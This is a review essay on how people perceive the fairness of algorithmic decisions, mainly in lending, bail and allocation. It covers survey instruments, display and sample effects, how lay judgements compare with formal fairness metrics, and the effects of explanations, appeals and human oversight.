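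Most of this list describes good development practice. A refused applicant can judge whether an explanation made sense to her, but not whether each step of the process was traceable or the training data resembled the population. If she answers anyway, she is guessing or giving her opinion of the bank. The list would better suit a survey of developers or an auditor's checklist. It is also untested, since the abstract mentions empirical validation but the paper leaves the validation survey to future work.

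*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the experience of users. Its questionnaire, in Bangla and English, has five scenarios: ride-hailing fares, beauty filters, YouTube advertisements, educational recommendations and the cultural values in an AI assistant's answers. In one, the respondent sees a fare of 320 taka while a friend with a nearly identical ride history sees 250 for the same trip. Respondents say whether this is fair, then rate a 20% price rise for an urgent trip to hospital and for a casual visit. The last two questions work well because they differ only in the purpose of the trip.

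The questionnaire mixes these questions about perception with others about awareness, harm, trust and what companies ought to do. Some wording also pushes people towards an answer. After judging the fare, everyone is asked why it is unfair, with "I think this is fair" as the last option. On most rating questions 5 is the strongest reaction, but on one it means "strongly disagree", which is easy to miss. Rasel and colleagues tried the questionnaire on eight to ten people and revised it. They were still collecting answers when they published, with a target of 450 to 500 people, and their analysis plan includes no test of reliability or of how the items group together. They do not yet have a scale, but other researchers could reuse some of their locally relevant questions.

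The best-tested new instrument is the Attitudes Toward Algorithmic Decision-Making Scale, which Bock and Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2025) developed and validated in three studies. It is broader than a fairness measure and covers beliefs about how objective, ethical and effective algorithmic decision-making systems are in general. A person can think that algorithms are usually objective and still find that one bank's system treated her unfairly. Using the scale alongside a fairness measure would help separate people's reactions to one system from the attitudes they already held.

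None of these is a validated, multidimensional measure of how fair a single algorithmic decision seems to the person who received it, so researchers still combine questions from earlier work. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants rated procedural, distributive and interpersonal fairness, and then fairness in general. They rated trust in a separate question, which at least keeps it distinct from fairness.

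### How the display changes the answer

Even a good question gets different answers depending on what people see before they answer it. In their 2021 experiment, van Berkel and colleagues divided 80 American crowdworkers evenly among four displays of the same data about borrowers and criminal defendants. Half the participants saw a written summary of three subgroups, and half saw a scatterplot. Within each half, some saw the records split by outcome, such as loans repaid and not repaid, and the others saw them all together.

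Each participant judged ten items of information that an algorithm might use, five for predicting loan repayment and five for predicting reoffending. They voted on whether the algorithm should use each item and rated how fair that would be from 0 to 100. The items included a demographic one, age, and others specific to the decision, such as the size of the loan or the number of earlier convictions. The researchers also included height and weight as a check, since anyone who understood the task should reject them, and most participants did. Five people got both comprehension questions wrong, which left 75 for the analysis.

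Overall, people were more likely to accept information presented in text than in a scatterplot, but the effect depended on the kind of information. In the fitted model, text roughly doubled the odds that someone would accept the size of the loan, but cut the odds of accepting age in a lending decision by more than half. The researchers suggest that scatterplots made differences between groups easier to see, which could explain the result for loan size but doesn't fit the result for age. In the criminal scenario, people were less willing to accept information when they were shown who had gone on to reoffend. Showing who had repaid made no clear difference in the lending scenario.

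Van Berkel and colleagues conclude from yes-or-no votes that scatterplots lowered perceived fairness, but they report no test of the display's effect on the 0–100 ratings. The ratings followed the votes closely, averaging 77 for information people accepted and 25 for information they rejected, so the display probably affected the ratings too. With about 19 people per display, the size of that effect is uncertain. The lending data contained no ages, so the researchers made them up from borrowers' incomes, and participants were judging a pattern that doesn't exist in real loans.

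Participants who saw scatterplots split by outcome were the least confident in their answers, and several said they couldn't read the graphs. The researchers recommend simpler displays without technical terms, comprehension checks, and testing at least two scenarios before generalising about a method. A deployer could easily exploit the display's effect on ratings by trying several displays of one system and publishing only the best rating. That rating would be genuine but almost worthless as a measure of perceived fairness.

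### Who answers

The 2023 review by van Berkel and colleagues compares research from the main conferences of two communities, CHI for human-computer interaction and FAccT for fairness, accountability and transparency. It also included papers on trust and equity, so its figures describe a wider field than fairness ratings. Of the 283 studies, 86 involved crowdworkers, 83 the general public, 82 people with a professional or personal stake, and 31 practitioners who design or build such systems. Crowdworker studies were by far the largest, with a median of 276 participants, compared with 16 in studies of people with a stake. The studies large enough for precise averages are therefore mostly those whose participants had the least connection to the system.

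Crowdworkers are convenient, but earlier research found that those on Amazon Mechanical Turk were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general. This matters for measuring perceived fairness because the make-up of a sample can shift the average rating without any change in the system. In the 2021 experiment, women gave an average rating of 52.9 and men 65.3. A sample with equal numbers of each would average 59.1, and one with four men to every woman would average 62.8.

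Most of the evidence is also Western. Among the 180 studies whose location the reviewers could work out, 97 had only American participants, two had participants from South America, and none had participants from Africa. Another 102 studies did not make clear where participants lived. Only 24% of studies reported participants' education and 12% their race, so readers often can't check whether the people most exposed to discrimination took part. FAccT papers reported participants' gender in 39% of studies, against 69% at CHI, and included no field studies.

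Many respondents will never face the decision they rate. Eleven of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed were about criminal justice, most prominently tools for assessing defendants before trial. A crowdworker who reads about such a tool probably thinks as a citizen who wants less crime and fair courts. That view is legitimate and suits a study of what the public will accept, but it is a poor substitute for the view of a jailed defendant awaiting a decision on release.

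### A protocol for a lender

A bank could avoid several of these problems by surveying its own applicants. Suppose it wants to know whether a better refusal message makes its decisions seem fairer. For three months, it sends each refused applicant either its current message or a new one, chosen at random. The new message gives the two factors that counted most against the applicant and explains how to correct a wrong record. Both messages must meet the legal requirements for refusals, and the lending model stays the same throughout.

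An outside research firm invites everyone who got either message to answer a short questionnaire within a week. The survey comes from an outside firm because people tend to give answers that please whoever is asking. In one experiment that van Berkel and colleagues cite, participants favoured a technology by a factor of 2.5 when they thought the interviewer had developed it. Applicants may also fear that criticism will harm their next application, so the firm should promise to give the bank only totals.

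Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Dimension | Statements |
|---|---|
| Overall | The decision on my application was fair. |
| Distributive | I got the result that someone with my finances should get. The decision reflected how likely I am to repay. |
| Procedural | The bank used correct information about me. The bank would correct a mistake if I reported one. |
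| Informational | The bank told me its real reasons. The reasons were specific enough to be useful. |
| Interpersonal | The message was respectful. The message was dismissive. (reversed) |

Respondents then answer an open question about what made the decision seem fair or unfair, and say whether they remember the message giving a reason. About ten people should work through the questionnaire aloud beforehand, to catch statements they misread. These nine statements are an illustration, and nobody has validated them. If the answers form a single factor, as they did for the chatbot scale, the bank should report one overall score instead of four.

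The bank should specify its main comparison, the average score under each message, before it sees any answers. It should also report results separately for applicants aged 25 or under and for older ones, because the overall average could hide dissatisfaction in the smaller group. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the bank needs about 142 answers per message in each age group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between messages. That is 568 answers in total, or 2,840 invitations if one person in five replies. To find out whether the new message helps one age group half a point more than the other, the bank would need twice as many.

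If the new message scores 4.1 and the old one 3.4, the bank can conclude that the new message raised perceived fairness among the refused applicants who replied. Refused applicants who didn't reply and people who never applied because they expected a refusal may feel differently. The result would not show whether customers will stay or what they think of the bank's reputation, which needs separate questions. It also would not show that the lending decisions are fair, because the same model made them under both messages.

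## Do people's judgements agree with formal fairness metrics?

Applicants who know only their own result can't tell whether a bank meets demographic parity, so researchers have shown people group results from hypothetical systems and compared their judgements with the metrics. In most of these experiments, people lean towards one definition of fairness, but which one differs from experiment to experiment.

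### Which definition people favoured

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked 100 crowdworkers to judge predictions of crime and another 100 to judge predictions of skin cancer. Each participant compared up to 20 pairs of equally accurate algorithms. For each pair, they saw the race and gender of ten hypothetical people, what each algorithm had predicted for them, and the actual outcomes. They then picked the algorithm they considered more discriminatory.

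Suppose the ten are five women and five men. One algorithm predicts that three of each will reoffend, and the other predicts it for five women and one man. Someone who cares about demographic parity will object to the lopsided predictions without checking who did reoffend. Someone who cares about error rates has to check. The researchers assumed that a person who follows a given metric picks algorithm 1 with probability

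exp(E₁) ÷ (exp(E₁) + exp(E₂))

where E₁ and E₂ measure how unequal the groups are on that metric under each algorithm. They started with equal odds on four metrics: demographic parity, equal overall error rates, equal false negative rates, and equal false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that are wrong). After each answer they updated the odds, and software chose the next pair to separate the metrics as quickly as possible.

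In a study by Srivastava and colleagues, demographic parity matched the judgements of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, with each match having a probability above 80%. No other metric matched more than 4%, and the remaining participants fitted none of the four. The researchers had preregistered the predictions that people would want equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

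A year later, a study of bail decisions reached a different conclusion. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) showed each of 502 crowdworkers one pair of models, with bar charts comparing white and African-American defendants. Every pair posed a trade-off. For example, one model might be 61% accurate for both groups but mistakenly deny bail to 45% of one group and 24% of the other. The second model might mistakenly deny bail to 35% of each group but be 79% accurate for one and 53% accurate for the other.

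More people preferred the model with equal rates of mistaken denial, by 54% to 15% when the unequal figures disadvantaged white defendants and by 57% to 18% when they disadvantaged African-Americans. The rest were unsure. Harrison and colleagues call a mistaken denial a false positive. The lending equivalent, refusing someone who would have repaid, was a false negative in the earlier loan example because "positive" there meant an approval.

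Participants also compared equal rates of mistaken denial with equal chances of bail, which is demographic parity. When white defendants were at a disadvantage, 47% preferred equal rates of mistaken denial and 16% preferred equal chances of bail. When African-American defendants were at a disadvantage, participants showed no significant preference.

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked crowdworkers about fairness between individuals instead of groups. In the scenario, two people each want to borrow $50,000, but the loan officer has only $50,000 to lend. The officer can give it all to the applicant with the better repayment rate, split it equally, or divide it in proportion to the two rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split is about $31,800 and $18,200. The crowdworkers rated each option from 1 to 9.

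In a first experiment, 200 people judged it fairer to split loan money between two applicants in proportion to their repayment rates than to split it equally, at all four pairs of rates tested. They also judged the proportional split fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%, but not clearly so when they were 90% and 10% or 100% and 20%. In a second experiment, 1,800 people were also told the applicants' race. They judged the proportional split fairer than giving everything to one applicant at every pair of rates, and fairer than the equal split at all but the closest pair.

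### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because the studies gave participants different options. Participants in the loan experiment could not choose demographic parity, because they were comparing two individuals, who have no group approval rates. Proportional division was impossible in the bail experiment, where a defendant either gets bail or doesn't. Srivastava and colleagues tested four metrics in their main experiment, but not equal false positive rates, which Harrison's participants favoured. When they tested a set that included false positives but not demographic parity, most people's choices could not be confidently matched to any metric, so the missing option can't be the whole explanation.

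Harrison and colleagues suspect that people followed demographic parity because the display made it the easiest metric to see. With ten figures on a screen, people can easily count how many women an algorithm flags, but to compare false negative rates they must count the mistakes in each group, remember them and divide. This fits what van Berkel and colleagues found when they showed people the same data as text and as scatterplots.

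Srivastava and colleagues partly tested this explanation by giving 20 people a version of the task with all four disparities already calculated. In the crime scenario, 17 of the 20 still matched demographic parity, which counts against the explanation. Only nine did in the cancer scenario. The paper describes both results as a majority, but nine of 20 is less than half. It is also well below the 73% in the larger experiment, although with so few people the drop could be due to chance.

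The tasks also differ in whether equality requires a trade-off. Pairs in the ten-person task did not necessarily involve one, so a participant could object to unequal predictions without giving up anything else. In the bail study, the chart showed that equal chances meant more mistakes about one group. I suspect the trade-off matters more than the pictures, though nobody has varied the two separately in one experiment.

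Stakes matter too. In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues offered three algorithms:

| Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 86% | 86% | 86% |

More people chose overall accuracy over equality when the algorithm screened for skin cancer than when it predicted flu severity, and more did so when it informed jail time than when it informed bail amounts. Participants were judging decisions about other people, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have answered differently if the algorithm could have made decisions about them.

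None of the three studies found unanimous agreement. Nine of the twelve versions of the bail study found no significant preference, and in each of those at least 24% of people favoured each side. A developer who followed the survey results would still leave a large minority unhappy. Srivastava and colleagues found far more agreement, with little difference between liberals and conservatives (80% and 74% matched demographic parity in the crime scenario). However, they matched each person to one of four metrics and did not ask how strongly people felt.

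### When a gap in accuracy looks justified

A model can apply one rule to everybody and still make more mistakes about one group, because that group's outcomes are harder to predict. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. The name refers to people far from the cut-off, or margin. Their risks affect the group averages, even though a small change in the cut-off would not change the decisions made about them.

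Suppose a hospital's tests divide the patients of Race A into two halves, one with an 88% chance of cancer and the other with a 12% chance. For Race B the tests are less informative, and the chances are 78% and 22%. A model that predicts cancer whenever the chance is above 50% will be correct for 88% of Race A patients and 78% of Race B patients. It would treat a patient with a 70% risk identically in either group, yet it fails any fairness metric that requires equal accuracy. Half of each group has cancer, so the gap comes from the tests rather than from different base rates, which can also produce one. Unless the hospital finds better tests for Race B, it can equalise accuracy only by making more mistakes on Race A patients.

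An accuracy metric would show the same ten-point gap if the cause were less innocent. For example, the hospital might have three times as many records for Race A, so the model may have learned less about Race B. Collecting more records for Race B might then close the gap.

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested whether people distinguish between these causes. In their example question, a model trained only on Race A is 88% accurate at predicting cancer and a model trained only on Race B is 78% accurate. There are three times as much training data for Race A, and nobody knows how the population is distributed. Participants then rated three candidates for the final model, from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair):

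| Final model | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups at the higher figure | 88% | 88% |
| Both groups at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Each group at its own figure | 88% | 78% |

Each of the 85 participants answered 28 such questions, one for every combination of seven descriptions of accuracy and four of the training data. The separate models were equally accurate (both 90% or both 70%), differed by ten points in either direction, or had no stated accuracy. The amount of training data was unstated, equal, three times larger for Race A, or 20 times larger for Race A.

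When the separate models were equally accurate, participants rated the two candidates with equal accuracy as fairer than the one with unequal accuracy. When participants knew nothing about the separate models, they gave the highest rating to the candidate with equal accuracy at the higher level. But when they saw a ten-point accuracy gap between the separate models, they gave the highest average rating to the candidate that kept the gap. They rated it significantly higher than the candidate with equal accuracy at the average level. The evidence that they preferred it to the candidate with equal accuracy at the higher level was weaker, with p below 0.1 in three of four comparisons.

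Raising Race B from 78% to 88% in that last comparison helps Race B without harming Race A, so it is hard to see why anyone would think it less fair. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants judged the candidates by how far they departed from the separate models. Some participants may also have doubted that a joint model could gain ten points for Race B, though they were told in the question to assume it.

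The cause of the gap seems to have mattered. When the group with more data also had the higher accuracy, the ratings of the three candidates did not differ significantly. When the group with more data had the lower accuracy, participants rated the candidate that kept the gap significantly higher in three of four comparisons. A shortage of records can't explain a gap of that kind, so it looks more like a real difference in difficulty. (The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, but its detailed results show this one.)

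The 85 participants were not typical patients. Tong and colleagues recruited them between November 2023 and January 2024 through a computer science department's mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups for data scientists, and 52 rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 5 or more out of 7. Another 295 people started the survey but either did not finish it or failed the quality checks. People who know that accuracy depends on the data may accept a gap more readily than a patient who belongs to Race B. The label "Race B" also leaves out any history of poor medical treatment, which might make a real patient doubt that her group is just harder to diagnose.

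### What lay people choose when they can look closely

The experiments described so far gave participants two to four options and a few minutes to think. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, gave 30 people without AI training nearly two hours each. With a researcher present, participants explored a model that classified applicants in a public dataset of 1,000 German credit records as good or bad risks. They chose which features to check for unfairness, picked a metric for each from a list of eight or made up their own, and set the largest gap they would tolerate.

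Four participants thought fairness meant judging people only on their ability to repay. The other 26 wanted to check whether particular features affected the outcome, and they chose six on average. They chose gender and foreign-worker status most often (21 people each), followed by age (20). But 15 people also chose having a registered telephone, and 12 chose the number of dependants. An audit limited to legally protected characteristics would have missed much of what concerned them.

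Their choices of metric were very different from the result of the ten-person task. Counterfactual fairness was the most popular, with 31 of the 128 pairings of a feature with a metric. It requires that changing only that feature would not change an applicant's result. Custom definitions, mostly combinations of existing metrics, came next with 28, and equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among creditworthy people, had 20. Demographic parity and two other metrics were the least popular, with three pairings in total. Twenty of the 26 people used different metrics for different features.

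This is a small qualitative study, and most participants were in their twenties with a university degree, so the counts shouldn't be read as public opinion. But it suggests that support for demographic parity is shallow. People who can see individual applicants and have time to read the definitions often ask whether a trait changed someone's result, which they can't learn from comparing approval rates.

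Participants also accepted only small gaps between groups. Their average tolerance was 6% for age under counterfactual fairness and 3.2% for foreign workers under equalised odds. Luo and colleagues compare these figures with the gap of about 10% that developers often accept and a legal benchmark of 20%. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks don't apply to the same quantities. Participants also gave up nothing by choosing a strict threshold, whereas a bank that had to turn away good customers to meet it might accept a larger gap.

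### Which inputs people accept

People also judge a system by the information it uses, whatever its results. Two objections to using race and gender recur, and participants in the German credit study raised similar ones, although they were choosing features to check, not inputs to remove. Sixteen said that traits such as gender and age have nothing to do with repaying a loan, and 12 objected to judging people by inherent traits or social labels. In the bail study, 35% of the explanations for calling a model biased mentioned its explicit use of race.

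If people object to a feature mainly because it seems irrelevant, evidence that it is useful should weaken their objection, and to some extent it does. Harrison and colleagues describe earlier work by Nina Grgić-Hlača and others in which about a fifth of people thought it fair to use race when predicting reoffending (they give the figure as 17% in one place and 21% in another). Support rose to 42%, still a minority, when people learned that using race made the predictions more accurate.

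*The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, by Estornell, Zhang and colleagues, reports a pilot survey of 50 people. Their ratings of how fair it was to use a feature rose almost one for one with their ratings of its relevance. Whether people could control the feature made no difference. In the main experiment, 1,404 crowdworkers believed that an algorithm was deciding whether to hire them to label pictures of dogs, but the decision was random. The simplest algorithm supposedly used only their performance on a test, another added age and eyesight, and the most accurate also used their parents' occupation and income.

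Rejected workers who saw the accuracy figures were more satisfied with the algorithms that used traits beyond their control, and thought those decisions better justified, than those who did not. Workers who did not see the figures were less willing to share a bonus with the person who had supposedly chosen the algorithm if it used their parents' income. Most of the 114 people who chose an algorithm thought the most accurate one was also the fairest. But workers with poor eyesight rated the process about one point lower on a five-point scale than other workers. The main experiment left out race and gender, so the finding that relevance matters may not apply to those traits.

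People rate a system as fairer when they are told that it ignores race and gender. Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, showed 575 full-time employees a job advertisement from a company that screened applicants with an algorithm. Everyone read that the algorithm was designed to be fair, and one group read nothing more. A second group also read that it was blind to protected characteristics, a third that it ensured similar interview rates for black and white applicants, and a fourth that it ensured similar rates for qualified black and white applicants. Procedural fairness averaged 3.57 out of 5 for the blind algorithm and 3.35 for the one with no further description. The algorithms that equalised interview rates did no better than the latter, scoring 3.31 and 3.39.

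Participants barely noticed the two parity metrics, so this doesn't show that people dislike them. Those who read about equal outcomes were not significantly more likely than the comparison group to say that the algorithm ensured equal outcomes, and the same was true of equal opportunities. Blindness is easier to grasp, but as Morse and colleagues point out, it is a weak safeguard because other data can carry the same information. Most people in the bail study seem to have overlooked this. When a model didn't use race but had unequal results, only 6% of the explanations suggested that race or some other sensitive trait might still have had an influence.

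A bank that wants to use a protected trait to help a disadvantaged group can therefore expect objections, although none of these experiments tested whether people object less when told that using race or gender would help a minority. The closest comparison is in the bail study, where participants chose between a model that used race and gave both groups equal chances of bail and a model that ignored race and gave them unequal chances. They showed no significant preference. The model using race did better than the earlier figure of a fifth would suggest, but participants were choosing between two flawed models and didn't have to approve of the one they picked.

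In the loan experiment, when one applicant's repayment rate was far higher, people thought it fairer to give him all the money than to split it equally, but only if he was black. Saxena and colleagues take this as some support for affirmative action. The support is weak, because the black applicant was also the better risk. Lowering the cut-off for a disadvantaged group is harder to accept, because it means lending to some applicants who are worse risks than those turned down from other groups.

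People also differ on which inputs are fair to use. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that political views and personal experience of bail decisions both affected these judgements. A bank that surveys only its successful customers could easily get a misleading answer.

### What a deployer can infer

The lender described earlier, which approves 75% of creditworthy applicants in each group, could publish its figures in two ways. If it announces approval rates of 55% for group A and 45% for group B, many readers will probably see discrimination, since unequal totals are easy to spot. If it announces that it refuses a quarter of creditworthy applicants in both groups, the bail study suggests that readers will react better. Both announcements describe the same model, so the lender can predict little about the reaction from meeting equalised odds until it knows which figures people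 will see.

The second announcement could also go badly. A fairness metric compares groups, but people also care about how many mistakes a system makes. In the bail study, 39% of participants rated at least one model as largely unbiased but not very fair. One objected that mistakenly denying bail to 35% of defendants was a high error rate, even though it was the same for both groups. A reader could make the same objection to refusing a quarter of creditworthy applicants.

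People may also judge a system fair when it fails a formal metric. One model in the bail study ignored race and granted bail to 65% of one group and 41% of the other, missing demographic parity by 24 points. Participants were shown this gap. When African-Americans had the higher rate, 81% of participants called the model mostly or completely fair, compared with 51% when white defendants had the higher rate. Each condition had about 40 people, and the difference between these two figures was not statistically significant.

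People may rate a system as unfair because they object to an input, to the number of mistakes, or to having software decide at all, so a low rating doesn't show that the system failed a fairness metric. In eight of the twelve bail conditions, participants significantly preferred a human judge to either model. Asking people for their reasons can narrow down the cause. If applicants complain that the bank used their postcode, for example, an auditor can check whether postcode stands in for ethnicity and how much using it changes approval rates.

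## What changes a fairness rating apart from how a system treats groups?

A bank's fairness rating can rise or fall while its approval and error rates for each group stay the same. The largest known influence is the applicant's own result. Explanations and a right of appeal also affect the rating. In some experiments, the rating also depends on whether people think a person or an algorithm made the decision.

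### The result people get

People tend to think a decision is fairer when it favors them. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, attribute this to self-interest and to outcome bias, the habit of judging a procedure by its result even when the result is a poor guide to the procedure's quality.

Their online experiment had 929 participants in Germany, who were close to the national population in age, gender and education. Each saw four scenarios in which an AI system allocated tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens or kindergarten places. Participants believed they were testing the system alongside 40 other people. They entered their preferences and waited while a countdown showed the others joining. In fact, the AI and the other people did not exist. The researchers gave each participant the option they wanted in two scenarios, picked at random,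 and something else in the other two.

They also varied the explanation. About a third of participants saw an empty screen before the result. Another third read a short summary of what the system had considered, such as their experience and preferred task. The rest got a long technical account, with a description of the optimisation algorithm, a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's preferences.

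Getting the preferred option raised ratings of distributive fairness by 1.44 points on a five-point scale. It raised ratings of procedural fairness by 0.83 points, although the procedure was the same either way. It also raised trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system, so any study that relates fairness to trust has to account for whether people got the option they preferred.

The explanations made no detectable difference on average. Esch and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if an effect exists with how probable they are if it doesn't. They counted 5 or more as conclusive evidence for an effect and 0.2 or less as conclusive evidence against one. The factors for the result were above 10<sup>150</sup> on every rating, and those for explanation were below 0.01. The data also favoured no interaction between the two, so an explanation did not generally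 soften a disappointing result. (Bayes factors depend on which effect sizes researchers treat as plausible beforehand, and these researchers kept their software's default settings, so the exact figures matter less than the direction.)

As in other vignette studies, participants knew the decisions would not affect them. Someone who needs a kindergarten place might read the explanation more carefully.

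People may rate a system well even when they know its process is biased, provided it gives them what they want. Esch and colleagues cite Wang, Harper and Zhu's experiment on "Master" status among the evidence for this.

### Explanations

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, removed the influence of the result by keeping it the same for everyone. Their 267 online participants each read one version of a story in which a bank refused Kim a loan to buy a house or go on holiday. The 24 versions differed in the purpose of the loan, whether the bank explained the refusal, whether Kim could contest it and whether a member of staff oversaw the system.

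All participants saw what information Kim had given the bank, such as income, credit score and number of dependants. Half also learned how much each item had counted for or against Kim, and what would have had to be different for the bank to approve the loan. This explanation strongly raised ratings of informational fairness, accounting for 22% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. It only partly affected ratings of procedural fairness. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the explanation thought the process was more consistent, perhaps because they could see that the bank applied standard criteria.

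Two differences in design help reconcile the experiments. Esch and colleagues asked about distributive and procedural fairness but not informational fairness, so they could not have found the main effect in Kim's loan study. Their explanations also described how the system worked in general, whereas Kim's explained a particular refusal and what might have changed it.

In a laboratory study of algorithms that divide goods between people, *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) found that making the algorithm's standards clear did not by itself raise perceived fairness. Explaining the outcome raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. An explanation can give people something to object to. Yurrita and colleagues describe a loan study by Schoeffer and others in which fuller explanations raised informational fairness but also led people to question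 how the bank used the factors in its decisions.

Explanations may also help some people more than others. In the 2023 loan study, explanations made the biggest difference to participants who said they knew little about AI, though this was another exploratory result. A few participants worried that more detail would make the explanation harder to follow for people without technical knowledge.

### The right to contest a decision

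Some participants in the loan study read that Kim could not contest the refusal. Others read that Kim could object and send more information, which the same system would assess. A third group read that Kim could ask someone not previously involved to make a completely new decision.

Both kinds of appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness, and neither did clearly better than the other. Contestability accounted for 14% of the otherwise unexplained variation in these ratings, but much of this came from one of the seven questions, which asked whether the decision could be corrected. On that question alone, it accounted for 46%. Participants who had just read that Kim could appeal would naturally agree that an appeal was possible.

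Participants were much less convinced that Kim had a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for being able to express one's views was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to object and −0.65 with a new human decision. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome were also below zero in all three groups. Nobody in the study saw an appeal, so the ratings reflect what people think of having the right to one, not what they would think after using it.

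Yurrita and colleagues also mention an experiment by Vaccaro and others in which none of the appeal designs raised perceived fairness. Letting people change the result themselves may work better. In the laboratory study by Lee and colleagues, participants who could redistribute the goods consistently rated the process as fairer. A bank can't let applicants approve their own loans, but it could let them choose between a smaller loan and a longer repayment period.

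### Human oversight

In half the versions of Kim's story, a bank employee checked the decision whenever the system's confidence was low. This had no detectable effect on ratings of procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. In exploratory analyses, oversight made the process seem slightly less consistent and more biased. Yet in their written answers, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, including some whose version already had it.

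The same research group got a different result two years later. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, based on one from Amsterdam. They first interviewed 21 people who rent out property to tourists, 19 of whom judged the decision-maker's ability partly by whether a person was involved.

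The researchers then showed 223 online participants one of two arrangements. In the first, the AI assessed a reported address, and its output alone determined whether the owner got a warning letter. In the second, the AI flagged the address, and a civil servant looked at the output and decided whether to send the letter. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, which are the three parts of trustworthiness in the model by Mayer and colleagues. They then rated the fairness of the process.

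The arrangement with a civil servant scored higher on ability, benevolence and integrity, although the integrity result came from an exploratory analysis. It also scored about 1.25 points higher on fairness, on a seven-point scale. Benevolence ratings were negative in both arrangements, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without, on a scale from −3 to 3. Ratings of ability and integrity statistically accounted for the whole effect on fairness. That doesn't prove they caused it, because participants answered all the questions in one sitting, and someone who already thinks a process is fair may rate whoever runs it as able and honest.

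Yurrita and colleagues think the human's role explains why oversight mattered in 2025 but not in 2023. Kim's bank employee stepped in only when the software was unsure, whereas the civil servant made every decision. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in their setting and fairness questions. In the 2025 study, participants had just spent several minutes thinking about the decision-maker's character, which may have made the human's presence more important to them. An experiment that gave the same employee both roles would show whether the role explains the difference.

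The rental study also found that people who agreed with the city's rental policy rated the decision-maker's integrity a little higher and the process as slightly fairer. A city could therefore get a low rating for its software because residents dislike the rule it enforces.

### The human or algorithm label

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, tested whether it matters who people think made a decision. In September 2016, 228 American crowdworkers read about a management decision made by either a manager or an algorithm. Some decisions called for "mechanical" skills, such as processing quantitative data, and others for "human" skills, such as subjective judgement.

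Participants in Lee's study thought the algorithm was less fair than the manager at human tasks, partly because they believed that it lacked intuition and could not make subjective judgements. Lee had predicted the opposite, reasoning that algorithms have no favourites. Participants rated the two as equally fair at mechanical tasks, but attributed the manager's fairness to authority and the algorithm's to efficiency and objectivity.

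The 2025 allocation experiment suggests that the type of task still matters, but not much. Esch and colleagues asked participants to place each task on a 100-point scale from entirely human to entirely mechanical, and people disagreed widely about the same task. Someone who placed it nearly 30 points closer to the mechanical end typically rated procedural fairness only 0.09 points higher and distributive fairness 0.11 points higher. Getting the preferred option had an effect about ten times as large. Because all the participants were judging an AI, the experiment can't show whether they would have rated a person differently.

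Lee's participants may have rated the algorithm lower because they expected it to do a worse job. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, tried to rule this out by showing people how well the decision-maker had done. Their 179 American crowdworkers saw ten loan applicants one at a time, each with an estimate of the chance of repayment. For each applicant, participants guessed whether the estimate was right, learned whether the applicant had repaid, and rated the estimate's fairness. The study attributed the same estimates to a "credit analyst" for some participants and to a "statistical model" for others.

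Participants who saw the "model" rated its predictions about a third of a standard deviation less fair. They were also about half a standard deviation less willing to see their own bank use it. The two labels got similar ratings until participants saw the first mistake.

Each participant saw the system wrongly mark four applicants as likely to default. In the unbiased version, it wrongly marked two of the four women who had repaid and two of the four men who had repaid. In the biased version, it wrongly marked all four women and none of the men.

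| Version | Women who repaid and were wrongly marked as likely to default | Men who repaid and were wrongly marked as likely to default |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Biased | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

When the first mistake came from the biased version, fairness ratings fell further for the model than for the analyst. By the end, participants rated the biased analyst about the same as the unbiased model, though with only about 45 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference between those two. An equal opportunity audit would distinguish them, because the unbiased model treats creditworthy men and women alike, while the biased analyst misjudges every creditworthy woman. Two participants who saw the biased analyst called the analyst fair in their written comments.

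Labelling a decision as algorithmic does not always lower its fairness rating. Students surveyed by Marcinkowski and colleagues thought university admissions by algorithm were fairer than admissions by a human committee. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, found that the label made no difference when students had a personal stake.

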